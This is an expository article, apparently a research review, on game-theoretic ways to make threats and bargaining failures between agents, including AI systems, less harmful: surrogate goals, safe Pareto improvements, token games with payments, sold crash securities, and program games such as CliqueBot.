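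Finally, A has to believe all this. Once the agent has the new goal, the agent has good reason to hide it, because anyone who knows about the goal can use it for extortion. Baumann thinks it's easier to announce the change before making it. Advanced AI might also let A inspect the agent or simulate it faithfully. If A still doesn't believe that the goal is real, it threatens B's real interests, and the agent responds as it would have without a surrogate, leaving B no better or worse off.

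A also has to learn about B's surrogate goal before it commits to a threat. If it commits before learning anything about B, it will probably threaten something most targets care about, such as their lives. Surrogate goals are therefore weakest against the uninformed commitments that a commitment race encourages.

### Giving the threatener a reason to switch

If the default and surrogate threats are equally good for A, it has no reason to switch to the surrogate threat, and even a small doubt about the surrogate goal can lead it to choose the default threat. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that the surrogate goal is fake and the agent will ignore surrogate threats. A then expects the agent to concede to a surrogate threat only 45% of the time, so the surrogate threat is worth 3.4 to A, while the default threat is still worth 4.

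B can make up for this by choosing a surrogate act that A loses less by carrying out. If A trusts B completely, reducing that loss from 2 to 1.9 makes the surrogate threat worth 4.05, which is enough. If A has a 10% doubt, the loss would have to fall below about 0.9. With a 20% doubt, even a surrogate threat that A could carry out at no loss would only match the default one. B would also have to make the agent concede more readily, at least 63% of the time if A still lost 2 by carrying out the act. B would then lose about 6.3 on average, still far less than 30.

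The Center on Long-Term Risk includes this kind of discount in its definition of concession equivalence. The discount may also expose B to threats that nobody would have bothered to make before. If A's cost falls from 2 to 0.9, A needs only an 8.3% chance of a concession to break even, down from 16.7%. A small discount has little effect, but A may need a large one if the two sides know little about each other.

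### What the two sides don't know

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener (A) that knows better than its target (B) how much each threat would harm A, for example by damaging its reputation. A picks the threat that harms it less, which may be the default threat even when B expects it to be the surrogate threat. B can make the surrogate threat less harmful to A on average, but this also strengthens A's bargaining position.

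In the model, if the threat is fully credible, B pays half the difference between the harm it fears and A's cost. For a harm of 50, B pays 24 if A's cost is 2 and 24.5 if it is 1. Each unit by which the surrogate lowers A's cost therefore raises B's payment by half a unit. In Baumann's example, the costs of the two threats vary independently around their averages, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. His formulas then give the following values.

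| How much cheaper the surrogate is for A on average | Chance that A chooses it | B's average extra payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

B can't make deflection very likely without giving up a meaningful amount of bargaining power, but this is worthwhile if the threatened harm is severe. If A would carry out its threat half the time, deflecting a harm of 50 saves B 25 on average. B then does best by making the surrogate about 3 units cheaper, because beyond that point the extra payments rise faster than the savings. For a mild threat, the extra payments could cancel most of the benefit.

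A may also be unsure how much the agent minds each act. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019), the threatener estimates how vulnerable each goal is to threats. Suppose A knows that B's real goal has a vulnerability of 1 and thinks the surrogate's is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The surrogate's average is 1.25, so it looks like the better target. But a cautious A may worry more about wasting a threat than about missing a large gain. One of Baumann's examples models this caution by valuing a threat at 1 − 1/*x*, where *x* is the vulnerability. Threatening the real goal is then worth 0 to A and threatening the surrogate is worth −0.25 on average, so A still threatens the real goal.

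A would switch only if B made the surrogate more than 25% more vulnerable in both cases, which would raise the average above 1.56. A risk-seeking threatener would switch without this added vulnerability. Baumann suspects that B can raise A's estimate more easily than it can remove A's doubts, which would make the problem worse. However, he isn't sure that real situations involve trade-offs this strong.

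### Why A might not believe in the goal

Baumann described other obstacles in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018). One is that people learn what an agent wants mainly by watching what it does. For example, an agent that often takes steps to stay alive clearly cares about survival. Ideally, an agent would never use resources on its surrogate goal, but then observers would have no evidence that the goal exists. The agent could use a few resources to demonstrate the goal, but that would leave fewer for its other goals. Baumann would prefer AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect, though that isn't reliably possible yet.

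Threateners may also judge a target by what is typical of its group, not by its individual traits. In a fist fight, people assume that a punch in the face will hurt because it hurts everyone. If someone claims to mind a light tap on the chest even more, the attacker will not believe them and will probably punch them. A surrogate goal may therefore work only if a large part of the population adopts it. Baumann thinks this could be one reason surrogate goals are so rare.

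A punch can also knock its victim out and end the fight, which a tap on the chest can't do. Many real threats have side effects like this. If A carried out a threat to destroy B's data centres, B would be less able to retaliate, and no harmless act would give A that advantage. B could offer A some other advantage to compensate, but it would be hard to match every such effect credibly.

Surrogate goals are also harder to use when a threat has several targets. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each family member adopts a different surrogate goal, a surrogate threat puts pressure on only one of them, so Bob may still prefer to threaten Alice's life. If they all share one surrogate goal, they may end up giving in to threats that would otherwise have concerned only one of them. Baumann proposes that surrogate goals overlap exactly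 as much as the real goals do. He admits that this would take a lot of coordination, and that some agents might do better by choosing a surrogate other than the one assigned to them.

### Formal objections and replies

Vojta Kovarik stated several objections more formally in a 2021 report, which the Center on Long-Term Risk includes in its list of work on surrogate goals. His main objection concerns what actors do before any threat arrives, since they may bargain more aggressively once they expect conflict to do little harm. His other objections concern the bargaining itself.

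An agent might waste effort defending its surrogate goal. If it fears water pistols as much as guns, it may start campaigning to ban water pistols. A narrower design could avoid this by making the agent fear a water pistol only when someone is using it as a substitute for a gun. Alternatively, the agent could keep its original goals, and both sides could agree beforehand to replace any real shot with a squirt of water.

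A threatener might try to look tough by refusing to make surrogate threats. If A and B deal with each other often and neither is sure what the other wants, A may insist on default threats now, hoping B will offer a bigger discount later. Kovarik thinks this is quite likely and sees no simple way around it. B could remove A's reason to hold out by announcing a fixed discount and never improving it, but B would then need another credible commitment.

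It may also be hard to leave the threatener's position unchanged. Kovarik replies that the arrangement is neutral by construction if both sides behave exactly as they would have without it. If they don't, the side that gains could compensate the side that loses, though he leaves the details open. When each side has private information, both could reveal it to a trusted intermediary, who would choose a substitute that suits both. This assumes that neither side worries about what its cooperation might reveal to the other.

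A surrogate goal also doesn't settle who gets what. A still wants 10 from B, and B still doesn't want to pay. Supporters accept this because surrogate goals are meant to make failed negotiations less harmful, not to prevent them.

Another objection is that people would already use surrogate goals if they worked. Perhaps they sometimes do. Two people in a shouting match may both stop short of using their fists, although fear of the police would explain that just as well. Baumann mentions the anger people feel when someone burns their flag or holy book, which could be a kind of surrogate for the success of their country or religion. But people find it hard to bind themselves and to act convincingly as though they had other goals, and if even one person ignores a harmless threat, everyone may go back to real ones. Laws against threats also reduce the need for such arrangements, and anyone who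 proposed one would be admitting to extortion. AI systems may be better at making commitments and showing that they mean them, so the lack of clear human examples is only weak evidence against the idea.

Kovarik also worries about helping the wrong people. For example, companies that found a way to avoid costly fights might also avoid price wars, which would hurt their customers. He considers this a problem for research on cooperation in general.

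### Threateners who want the harm

A surrogate goal can deflect a threat only if the threatener chose the harm because the target would hate it. If A threatens to seize B's factory because A wants the factory, no harmless act can replace the seizure. The same is true if A wants B, or someone B cares about, to suffer.

Suppose A would gain 3 by carrying out its default threat, instead of losing 2. At a concession rate of one half, the default threat is worth 6.5 to A and the surrogate threat is worth 4. B could get A to switch to the surrogate threat by making the agent concede to surrogate threats at least 71% of the time. B would lose about 7.1 on average, which would be worthwhile for B but would also give an ordinary extortionist a reason to pretend to be cruel. If A would gain more than 10 from the harm, it would prefer doing the harm to having its demand met, so no rate of concession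 to the surrogate threat would be enough.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (February 2026) estimates how common such actors might be. It defines fanatics by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into good and evil, and their willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. It puts the number of people who could meet this definition at roughly 500 million to 1 billion, or 6–12% of the world's population. The figure depends heavily on where one sets the threshold, and comes mostly from survey answers about ideological violence.

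The essay also reports a survey on punishment in six countries. Participants were asked whether people should create a hell, if none exists, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The strictest count includes only those who agreed, said elsewhere in the survey that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserves this. They made up 11–14% of the sample in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

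These numbers probably overstate the danger. Only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed met the criteria for inclusion, the online samples were not representative of the countries' populations, and many participants gave contradictory answers. People may also say they want a hell without being willing to do anything to create one. Still, support for creating a hell was somewhat more common among people who scored higher on measures of sadism and fanaticism.

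The risk of extortion depends on how many such people control a powerful actor. The essay counts only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. This share could grow, because fanatics are more willing than most people to seize power by force, and a small group with a very capable AI system might not need a state. The essay also argues that several powers may coexist indefinitely, with fanatics permanently controlling a small part of the universe.

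Fanatics may be especially hard to bargain with because others believe their threats more readily than their promises. More of their threats are therefore likely to fail, and a surrogate goal is unlikely to deflect these threats.

Surrogate goals could still work on some fanatics. Someone who wants heretics to suffer may have no interest in hurting animals, and could accept a harmless substitute for a threat against animals. Surrogate goals would not protect the heretics, because a fanatic might punish them without making any demands.

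## Safe Pareto improvements in delegated games

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study whether people who hand a negotiation to someone else can change the instructions so that everyone is sure to do no worse than under the original instructions, even if nobody can predict how the negotiation will go. They call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI). Surrogate goals, which Oesterheld had proposed earlier, are a special case.

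In their set-up, *principals* hand a game to *delegates*, who might be people paid under a contract or AI systems whose goals a smart contract specifies. By default, each principal tells its delegate to do as well as it can. The principals can publish their instructions, bind the delegates to them, and make one instruction depend on another. The delegates then choose simultaneously and cannot make commitments of their own. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that each delegate wants only what its principal tells it to want, whereas much of the economics of delegation is about agents with their own agendas.

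The principals don't know how their delegates will play. If they could agree on the odds of each outcome, they could calculate their expected payoffs and sign a deal that gives everyone more. But many games have several equilibria, and there is no accepted way to predict which one the players will reach. In Chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve, and then no compromise looks attractive to both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that the drivers have a reason to say they expect this even when they don't.

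### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, with a desert between them where geologists have just found oil. Each country can raise an army or send only its leader, and can either demand the desert or hold back. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first and Bobbesia's second.

| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: armed demand | Bobbesia: armed restraint | Bobbesia: unarmed demand | Bobbesia: unarmed restraint |
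|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Armed restraint | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Unarmed demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Unarmed restraint | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so having an army is better whatever the other country does. The delegates will therefore raise armies, and if both then demand the desert, the countries go to war.

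The countries can avoid this by telling their delegates to choose only between the two unarmed options, and to dislike a clash of unarmed demands as much as they would have disliked war. The delegates then face the same problem with the options renamed, so if they would have made armed demands before, they should now make unarmed ones.

| What the delegates would have done | What they do instead | Payoffs before | Payoffs after |
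|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | Both demand, unarmed | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | The same, unarmed | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | The same, unarmed | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | The same, unarmed | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new instructions eliminate war and change nothing else. In the original game's only symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. If the delegates play this equilibrium, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Even without knowing these odds, the countries can see that the new instructions won't leave either of them worse off.

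The delegates have to treat the unarmed clash as a disaster. If they used the countries' true payoffs, demanding would always be better than holding back, so both would demand and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert and received 2 would then be worse off.

Each country also has to make its instruction conditional, for example "play the unarmed game if the other country's instruction matches this one, and otherwise make an armed demand". Without the condition, the other country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour and get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional instructions like these can form an equilibrium for any SPI. The proof assumes that default play gives each principal at least what it could secure if the others treated it as harshly as possible, which is 0 in the Demand Game. In such an equilibrium, neither country would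 gain by leaving the arrangement once both are in it, but the proof doesn't show that they will enter it.

### What makes an improvement safe

Let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game that the principals tell their delegates to play instead. Let Π(Γ) and Π(Γˢ) be the outcomes the delegates would reach in each, which nobody knows in advance, and let *u*ᵢ be the true payoff of principal *i*. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

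*u*ᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every principal *i*, with certainty.

The SPI is *strict* if there is also some chance that at least one principal gains.

An SPI is certain to leave no player worse off than they would have been without it, whereas an ordinary bargain can raise everyone's average payoff and still leave one side worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, telling both delegates to cooperate is an SPI, because everyone expects them to defect otherwise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the same test to any change in how the players' programs choose, not only to changes in the delegates' goals.

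Only one of the two games will be played, so the principals can't compare the outcomes directly. They need a link between the outcomes of the two games, such as "if the delegates would have gone to war, they will clash unarmed instead". Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a link an *outcome correspondence*. They prove that a new game is an SPI exactly when some correspondence holds under which no principal ever does worse. To find correspondences, they make two assumptions about the delegates.

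One assumption is that delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do, and that removing such actions does not change how they play. This is a standard assumption for games played once, but it can fail if the delegates meet repeatedly or can bind themselves, which makes it a serious restriction for AI-backed actors in a commitment race.

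The other assumption is that delegates play *isomorphic* games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the actions and rescaling the payoffs turns one into the other. Rescaling replaces each payoff *v* with *mv* + *b*, where *m* is positive and both *m* and *b* can differ between players. This doesn't change a player's preferences, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer.

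Names and context can matter, however. Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, even if the payoffs give them no reason to. A general may see a clash of armies differently from a clash of leaders, even if the instructions assign them the same payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest including relevant context in the description of the game, so that two games count as alike only if their contexts match too. This makes the assumption more believable but less useful, because the unarmed game is meant to put the delegates in a less dangerous context.

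Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the assumptions don't contradict each other by imagining that every delegate owns a book with one page for each kind of game. The delegate crosses out the dominated actions, finds the page that matches what is left and does what it recommends. Such delegates would satisfy both assumptions. It would take experiments to find out whether real people or AI systems do.

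An outsider who decides which game other people will play can use the same reasoning. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a friend choosing a game for Alice and Bob. To tell whether they would do better playing Chicken or receiving $5 each, the friend would have to guess how they would play. But suppose the friend is choosing between two versions of Chicken. The first has an extra action that nobody would use. The second removes that action, doubles the first version's remaining payoffs and adds 4 to each. Every outcome of the second version is better for both players than the matching outcome of the first, so the friend should choose the second.

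### Better than the default, but not always the best choice

Some SPIs require only one principal to change its instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two players each deploy a robot. The robots do better if they work on the same project, but the players disagree about which project is best. Robot 2 manages a resource that both robots need. By default, Robot 1 tries to steal it, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows them both down.

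Player 1 can forbid its robot from stealing and tell it to value the projects as if the stealing and guarding were still going on. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource, and the robots should choose the same projects as before.

| Projects chosen by Robots 1 and 2 | Payoffs by default | Payoffs if Robot 1 cannot steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
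| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Both players gain in every case. But it would be simpler for Player 1 to bind its robot to work honestly on Project 2. Robot 2's best response is to join it there, and Player 1 gets 5, the most it could get from the SPI.

The theoretical justification for SPIs has a gap. The definition compares an SPI only with the default, but a principal can also give other instructions, and one of these may be better for it than the SPI.

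Agreements between the principals have the same problem. In a game that Oesterheld and Conitzer construct, suppose the delegates would reach payoffs of (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half. The principals could instead agree on an outcome worth 3 to each, which is better for both than an average of 2. No SPI can achieve this gain, because whenever the delegates would have reached (4, 0), an SPI has to give the winner at least 4, and no feasible outcome does that while giving the loser more than 0. Principals who trust their estimate of the odds should still agree to the outcome worth 3 to each.

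One possible reply starts from Oesterheld and Conitzer's point that principals delegate because they can't evaluate the game themselves. Without probabilities, the only widely accepted reason to prefer one option to another is that it does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. An SPI passes this test against the default, but a bold commitment doesn't, because it may turn out much better or much worse. However, failing the test doesn't rule out the bold commitment. A principal might say that it trusts its delegate to be bold when boldness is wise, but by assumption only the principal can make commitments.

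They also point out that a bold commitment may provoke resistance. Many people seem bound by fairness or a desire for revenge to resist anyone who tries to coerce them. Even someone who can't make formal commitments may want a reputation for resisting coercion, whereas a reputation for going along with SPIs would usually be an advantage. In the robot example, Player 2 might give up its payoff of 3 to stop Player 1 from profiting from a bold commitment.

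Another reply is that Aliceland can decide how hard its delegate should push for the desert separately from what should happen if both delegates push. If it wants a tougher line than its delegate would take by default, it can order that line and still offer to replace a war with an unarmed clash. However tough Aliceland decides to be, it does at least as well with the offer as without it, so the best instruction without an SPI is no better than the same instruction with one.

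This works only if the two decisions really are separate. Suppose both delegates would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, but Bobbesia's delegate now demands it half of the time because a clash has become harmless. Aliceland's average payoff is then 0.75, the same as before the SPI. If Bobbesia's delegate demanded the desert any more often, the SPI would leave Aliceland worse off. Separating the decisions therefore solves only part of the problem, because someone still has to ensure that the delegates bargain as they would have if war were still possible.

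### Token games

In the Demand Game, each country must be able to check what the other's delegate wants. That may be possible for some AI systems, but it is hard to imagine when the decision takes place in the minds of people with a stake in the outcome. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore looks for SPIs that rely only on promises others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. Courts and the risk of a damaged reputation can hold a country to a promise to withdraw a ship much more easily than to a promise to want something different.

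The main tool is the *token game*. Each player privately writes down a move, and both reveal their moves at the same time. The moves mean nothing in themselves, but the players have promised in advance what they will do in the real dispute after each combination.

In one example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can assert its claim by sending its navy or making an announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each, and if both send their navies, they each lose 10. Suppose both countries expect to get nearly 5, or at least say so. They can't sign an agreement that satisfies both, because no outcome gives them more than 7 combined.

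A token game gets around this by replacing every payoff *v* with 0.6*v* + 2. A country that would have won still gets 5, one that would have given way gets 2 instead of 0, and joint control is worth 3.2 to each instead of 2. By this formula, a naval clash gives each country −4 instead of −10, although the table in the paper gives −5.5. The gains come from outcomes the countries would never reach by default, in which both claim the entire seaway but only one sends its navy. The one that does gets 8 and the other gets −1. If the token game has a winner, the countries hold a lottery to decide which of them sends its navy, and the winner has a two-thirds chance of being chosen. Public random numbers let everyone check that the lottery was fair and that the countries carried out the result.

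A clash in a token game is less harmful than in the original game, but it still harms the players. The delegates in the Demand Game could make a clash harmless because they still treated it as a war. In a token game, the players choose for themselves based on their real preferences, so the risk of a clash must deter them as much as before, relative to what they could win.

### Chicken at half the stakes

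The 2026 paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld adds payments to token games. In one example, Player 1 can dare or swerve, and Player 2 can dare, swerve or concede.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Swerving is always better for Player 2 than conceding, so by default nobody expects a concession, and the game reduces to ordinary Chicken. In the token game, each payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5.

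| | Player 2 plays "dare" | Player 2 plays "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 plays "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

The crash at (−9, −9) has become (−2, −2), and no outcome is worse for either player. If Player 1 plays "dare" and Player 2 plays "swerve", Player 2 really concedes, and Player 1 receives a payoff of 8 and pays 3 of it to Player 2. The other two outcomes without a crash work the same way, with payments of 5 and 4. If both play "dare", they hold a lottery in which they really crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an average payoff of −2.

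The token game preserves the incentives of the original game. Compared with swerving, a player who dares in the original game gains 2 if the other swerves and loses 10 if the other dares. In the token game, the player gains 1 or loses 5. In both games, daring is worthwhile only if the probability that the other player dares is below 1/6. If the players agreed to take 4 each instead of crashing whenever both dared, daring would always be the better choice and the token game would no longer resemble Chicken.

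Oesterheld and Conitzer note a difficulty with using any such arrangement for Chicken. Drivers win admiration by accepting a grave risk, so an agreement that reduces the risk may also make winning worth less. The same difficulty could arise for an actor that makes threats to earn a reputation for ruthlessness.

### When a safe improvement exists

The payments in this example came from an outcome with a total value of 8, which the players would never have reached by default. Without some unused source of value like this, an SPI may be impossible. If an outcome already has the largest total available, one player can gain only if the other loses, so an SPI has to leave both payoffs in that outcome unchanged. An SPI must also replace each of a player's payoffs *v* with *mv* + *b*, using the same *m* and *b* for all of them. If this leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of that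 player's payoffs unchanged. The same is true if it leaves a payoff between the player's lowest and highest unchanged, because otherwise the payoffs on one side of it would fall.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld turn this reasoning into an exact condition. With payments, a token SPI exists if no outcome the players might reach by default has the largest possible total payoff. If some of these outcomes do, a token SPI exists only if at least one player receives the same payoff in all of them, that payoff is the player's best or worst, and the player has some other payoff that can improve.

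Removing the option to concede leaves *Symmetric Chicken*, with payoffs of (−9, −9), (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3). Every outcome except the crash has the largest total, 6, and gives each player 5, 3 or 1. Payments alone therefore can't produce an SPI. If Player 1's payoff for winning rises from 5 to 6, that victory becomes the only outcome with the largest total. An SPI can then raise Player 1's payoffs in the other outcomes, for example from −9 to −6 in a crash, but it can't help Player 2.

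The earlier extortion example fails the test in the same way as Symmetric Chicken. The two sides' payoffs sum to zero both when A makes no threat and when B concedes, but each side's payoff differs between the two cases. Payments and tokens therefore can't soften the threat, although a surrogate goal can.

Players can sometimes create an SPI by promising to destroy some of their own gains after certain outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this *money burning*. It helps when raising one player's payoff would otherwise give the other too much for the formula to hold. When ordinary token games offer no SPI in a two-player game, money burning can benefit at most one player.

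### Selling the risk of a crash

In Symmetric Chicken, the players could avoid every real crash if they could transfer the value they saved to someone else. If they kept it, a crash would no longer be bad enough to deter them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that they sell it in advance to an *outside bettor*.

The players create a security that pays its owner 24 if both play "dare" in a token game, and nothing otherwise. The 24 is the difference between the best total, 6, and the total in a crash, −18. If both play "dare", they take a safe outcome such as (3, 3) instead of crashing, and each pays the owner 12, which leaves each at −9, as a crash would have. They keep the money from selling the security whatever happens, so the sale doesn't affect their incentives.

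In the game's mixed equilibrium, each player dares with probability 1/6, so both dare one time in 36. The players' expected joint welfare is 16/3. A bettor who expects this equilibrium should value the security at 2/3. If the bettor pays that much, expected joint welfare rises to 6, the most the game allows.

This result depends on several assumptions. The players must make no commitments before the sale other than the token game itself, because they could otherwise raise the price by making a crash more likely. The bettor must have no influence over the players, and the players must not learn anything about each other from the price. An escrow service can prevent this by keeping the price hidden until they have finished. The players must also be able to make payments without losses or budget limits, and must value each extra unit of money equally. The increase to 6 also requires a bettor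 who judges the odds correctly and pays the full expected value, which might happen if several bettors with the same beliefs compete at an auction.

If the players only want some improvement, any price above zero is enough, so they just have to find someone who believes a crash is possible and will pay something for the chance. On these assumptions, an SPI is impossible only if every outcome the players might reach has the same total and no other outcome has a larger one. The bettor takes an ordinary gamble and can lose money. If nobody wants the gamble, two separate groups of players could exchange securities, so that each group receives what the other would have wasted.

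The same method could turn an executed threat into a payment. Suppose A is certain to threaten B, and B will refuse half of the time. If B refused, the security would pay 52, with B owing 50 and A owing 2, and nobody would carry out the threat. A well-informed bettor would pay 26 for it. If A and B split the 26 equally, A's expected gain from the threat would rise from 4 to 17, which would attract extortionists. If B kept all of it, A's expected gain would stay at 4 and B's expected loss would fall from 30 to 4.

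But B must be able to pay a sum whose loss would be as bad for it as the harm itself, which is unlikely if the threat is to kill someone. A bettor who owns the security also gains from a refusal and may try to provoke one. For a threat large enough to affect the future of civilisation, it may be impossible to find an outsider with enough money and no influence.

### How often random games allow an SPI

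To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each size from 3×3 to 9×9, a total of 350,000. They drew each payoff independently between 0 and 1 and removed strictly dominated actions. They then searched for the SPI with the largest gain in joint welfare, treating all remaining outcomes as equally likely. The results below combine all sizes.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games in which both players can gain | Average gain in joint welfare |
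|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| The same, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Changing what delegates want | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| The same, with duplicate actions | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.048 |
| The same, with payments instead of duplicates | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
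| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

Duplicate actions are copies of an existing action that the delegates can value differently.

Token games with payments allow an SPI in far more games than the other methods do, but in 71% of those games only one player can gain. The other has no reason to object or to help. The player who gains can't simply offer a fixed fee for cooperating, because there is always a chance of reaching an outcome that the SPI doesn't improve, and the fee would then leave that player worse off. If players will only take part when both can gain, token games with payments lose most of their advantage over the other methods.

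Sauerberg and Oesterheld repeated the analysis under the stronger assumption that players never choose an action that is worse than some random mixture of other actions. This increased the rate for changing what delegates want from 6.4% to 8.5%, and the rate for token games with payments from 46.3% to 51.6%. Drawing the payoffs from a bell curve made little difference to how the methods compared.

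### Agreeing on which SPI to use

Many games have more than one SPI, and the principals may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*. Suppose the Demand Game had another kind of unarmed demand, and Aliceland would peacefully get the desert if both sides made that demand. Aliceland would want to replace war with that outcome, while Bobbesia would prefer the original SPI. In other games, one SPI might mainly improve the worst outcome while another improves all the rest, and the principals would need to estimate how likely each outcome is to know which SPI they prefer. The principals then have to bargain over which SPI to use, and if they can't agree, they are left with the default.

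Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a principal can benefit without solving this problem. It can offer to accept whichever SPI the other side demands, as long as no further SPI would improve on it. In the Demand Game, any such SPI removes war, so even a side that always gives way has much less to fear. A symmetric game may also have a symmetric SPI that both sides find natural. If both sides offer to accept any such SPI, one of them still has to propose one, but Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this a smaller problem. Renegotiation programs partly solve the selection problem when the two sides start from different proposals.

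Giving way looks less attractive in the random games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked at cases in which both players could gain but preferred different SPIs. When one player got its favourite SPI, the other received on average 46% of its own largest possible gain if the SPI worked by changing what delegates want, 15% in token games without payments, and 9% in token games with payments. If the players instead compromised on the Nash bargaining solution, each got 82%, 68% and 62% of its largest gain, respectively. Payments make SPIs more common, but they also increase disagreement over which SPI to choose.

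These percentages assume that each player knows how much every SPI is worth to the other. But that value depends on how the other player expects the original game to go, and players may want to hide or exaggerate their expectations.

### Random games and real threats

The 46% success rate in random games is not an estimate of the share of real threats that token games with payments could defuse. Payoffs in these games all lie between 0 and 1, so no outcome resembles a war or a massacre that is far worse than every other outcome. The games also draw each player's payoffs separately, whereas an extortionist chooses a harm because the target would hate it. Finally, the count includes any SPI with a total gain of more than a billionth, however little it would matter.

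Treating the remaining outcomes as equally likely can also be misleading. In the Demand Game, it would put the chance of war at 1 in 4, compared with 1 in 16 in the symmetric equilibrium. If the delegates were reckless, it could instead understate that chance.

Real threats may be easier to defuse than random games suggest, because negotiators can invent options outside the original payoff table, such as a harmless act to threaten instead. They may also be harder to defuse, because the parties can break their promises, a payment may cost more than it is worth, and some threateners want to do the harm. To estimate how many threats SPIs could defuse, researchers would have to start with games that model extortion and find out which commitments the parties could enforce.

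## Renegotiation when demands clash

Most of the SPIs described so far need both sides to agree on new instructions or a token game before anyone bargains. Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé of the Center on Long-Term Risk looked for one that each side would choose on its own. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, each party keeps its original demand and adds a clause that takes effect only if the demands clash. Unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's principals, these parties have definite beliefs about what the others will do, and each maximises its own expected payoff.

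### Programs that read each other

In a program game, players submit programs that read each other before acting, so each program works as a conditional commitment. The economist Preston McAfee described a simple example for the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1984. His program, now often called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Three possible programs do as follows against each other, with the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

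| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Always defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, neither can gain by switching. CliqueBot also does at least as well as "always defect" against every program in the table, so a player has reason to choose it without consulting the other. Its weakness is that it defects against any program that differs from it by even a single character.

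### Why folk theorems do not settle the bargaining

A *folk theorem* is a result in game theory showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved one for conditional commitments. Roughly, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could secure against a hostile opponent. The method extends CliqueBot. Each program plays its part in the chosen outcome if the other program does the same, and otherwise punishes the other player.

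This result helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players want to move from defection to cooperation, but much less when they want different things. Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource and both get nothing if they fight. If both submit "split it equally with an identical program, otherwise fight", neither can do better by changing its program. The same is true if both programs specify an 80–20 split, or a 20–80 one. The theorem shows that all these outcomes are possible but not which one to expect. If one AI submits the equal version and the other the 80–20 version, they fight, even though either program would be in equilibrium with a copy of itself.

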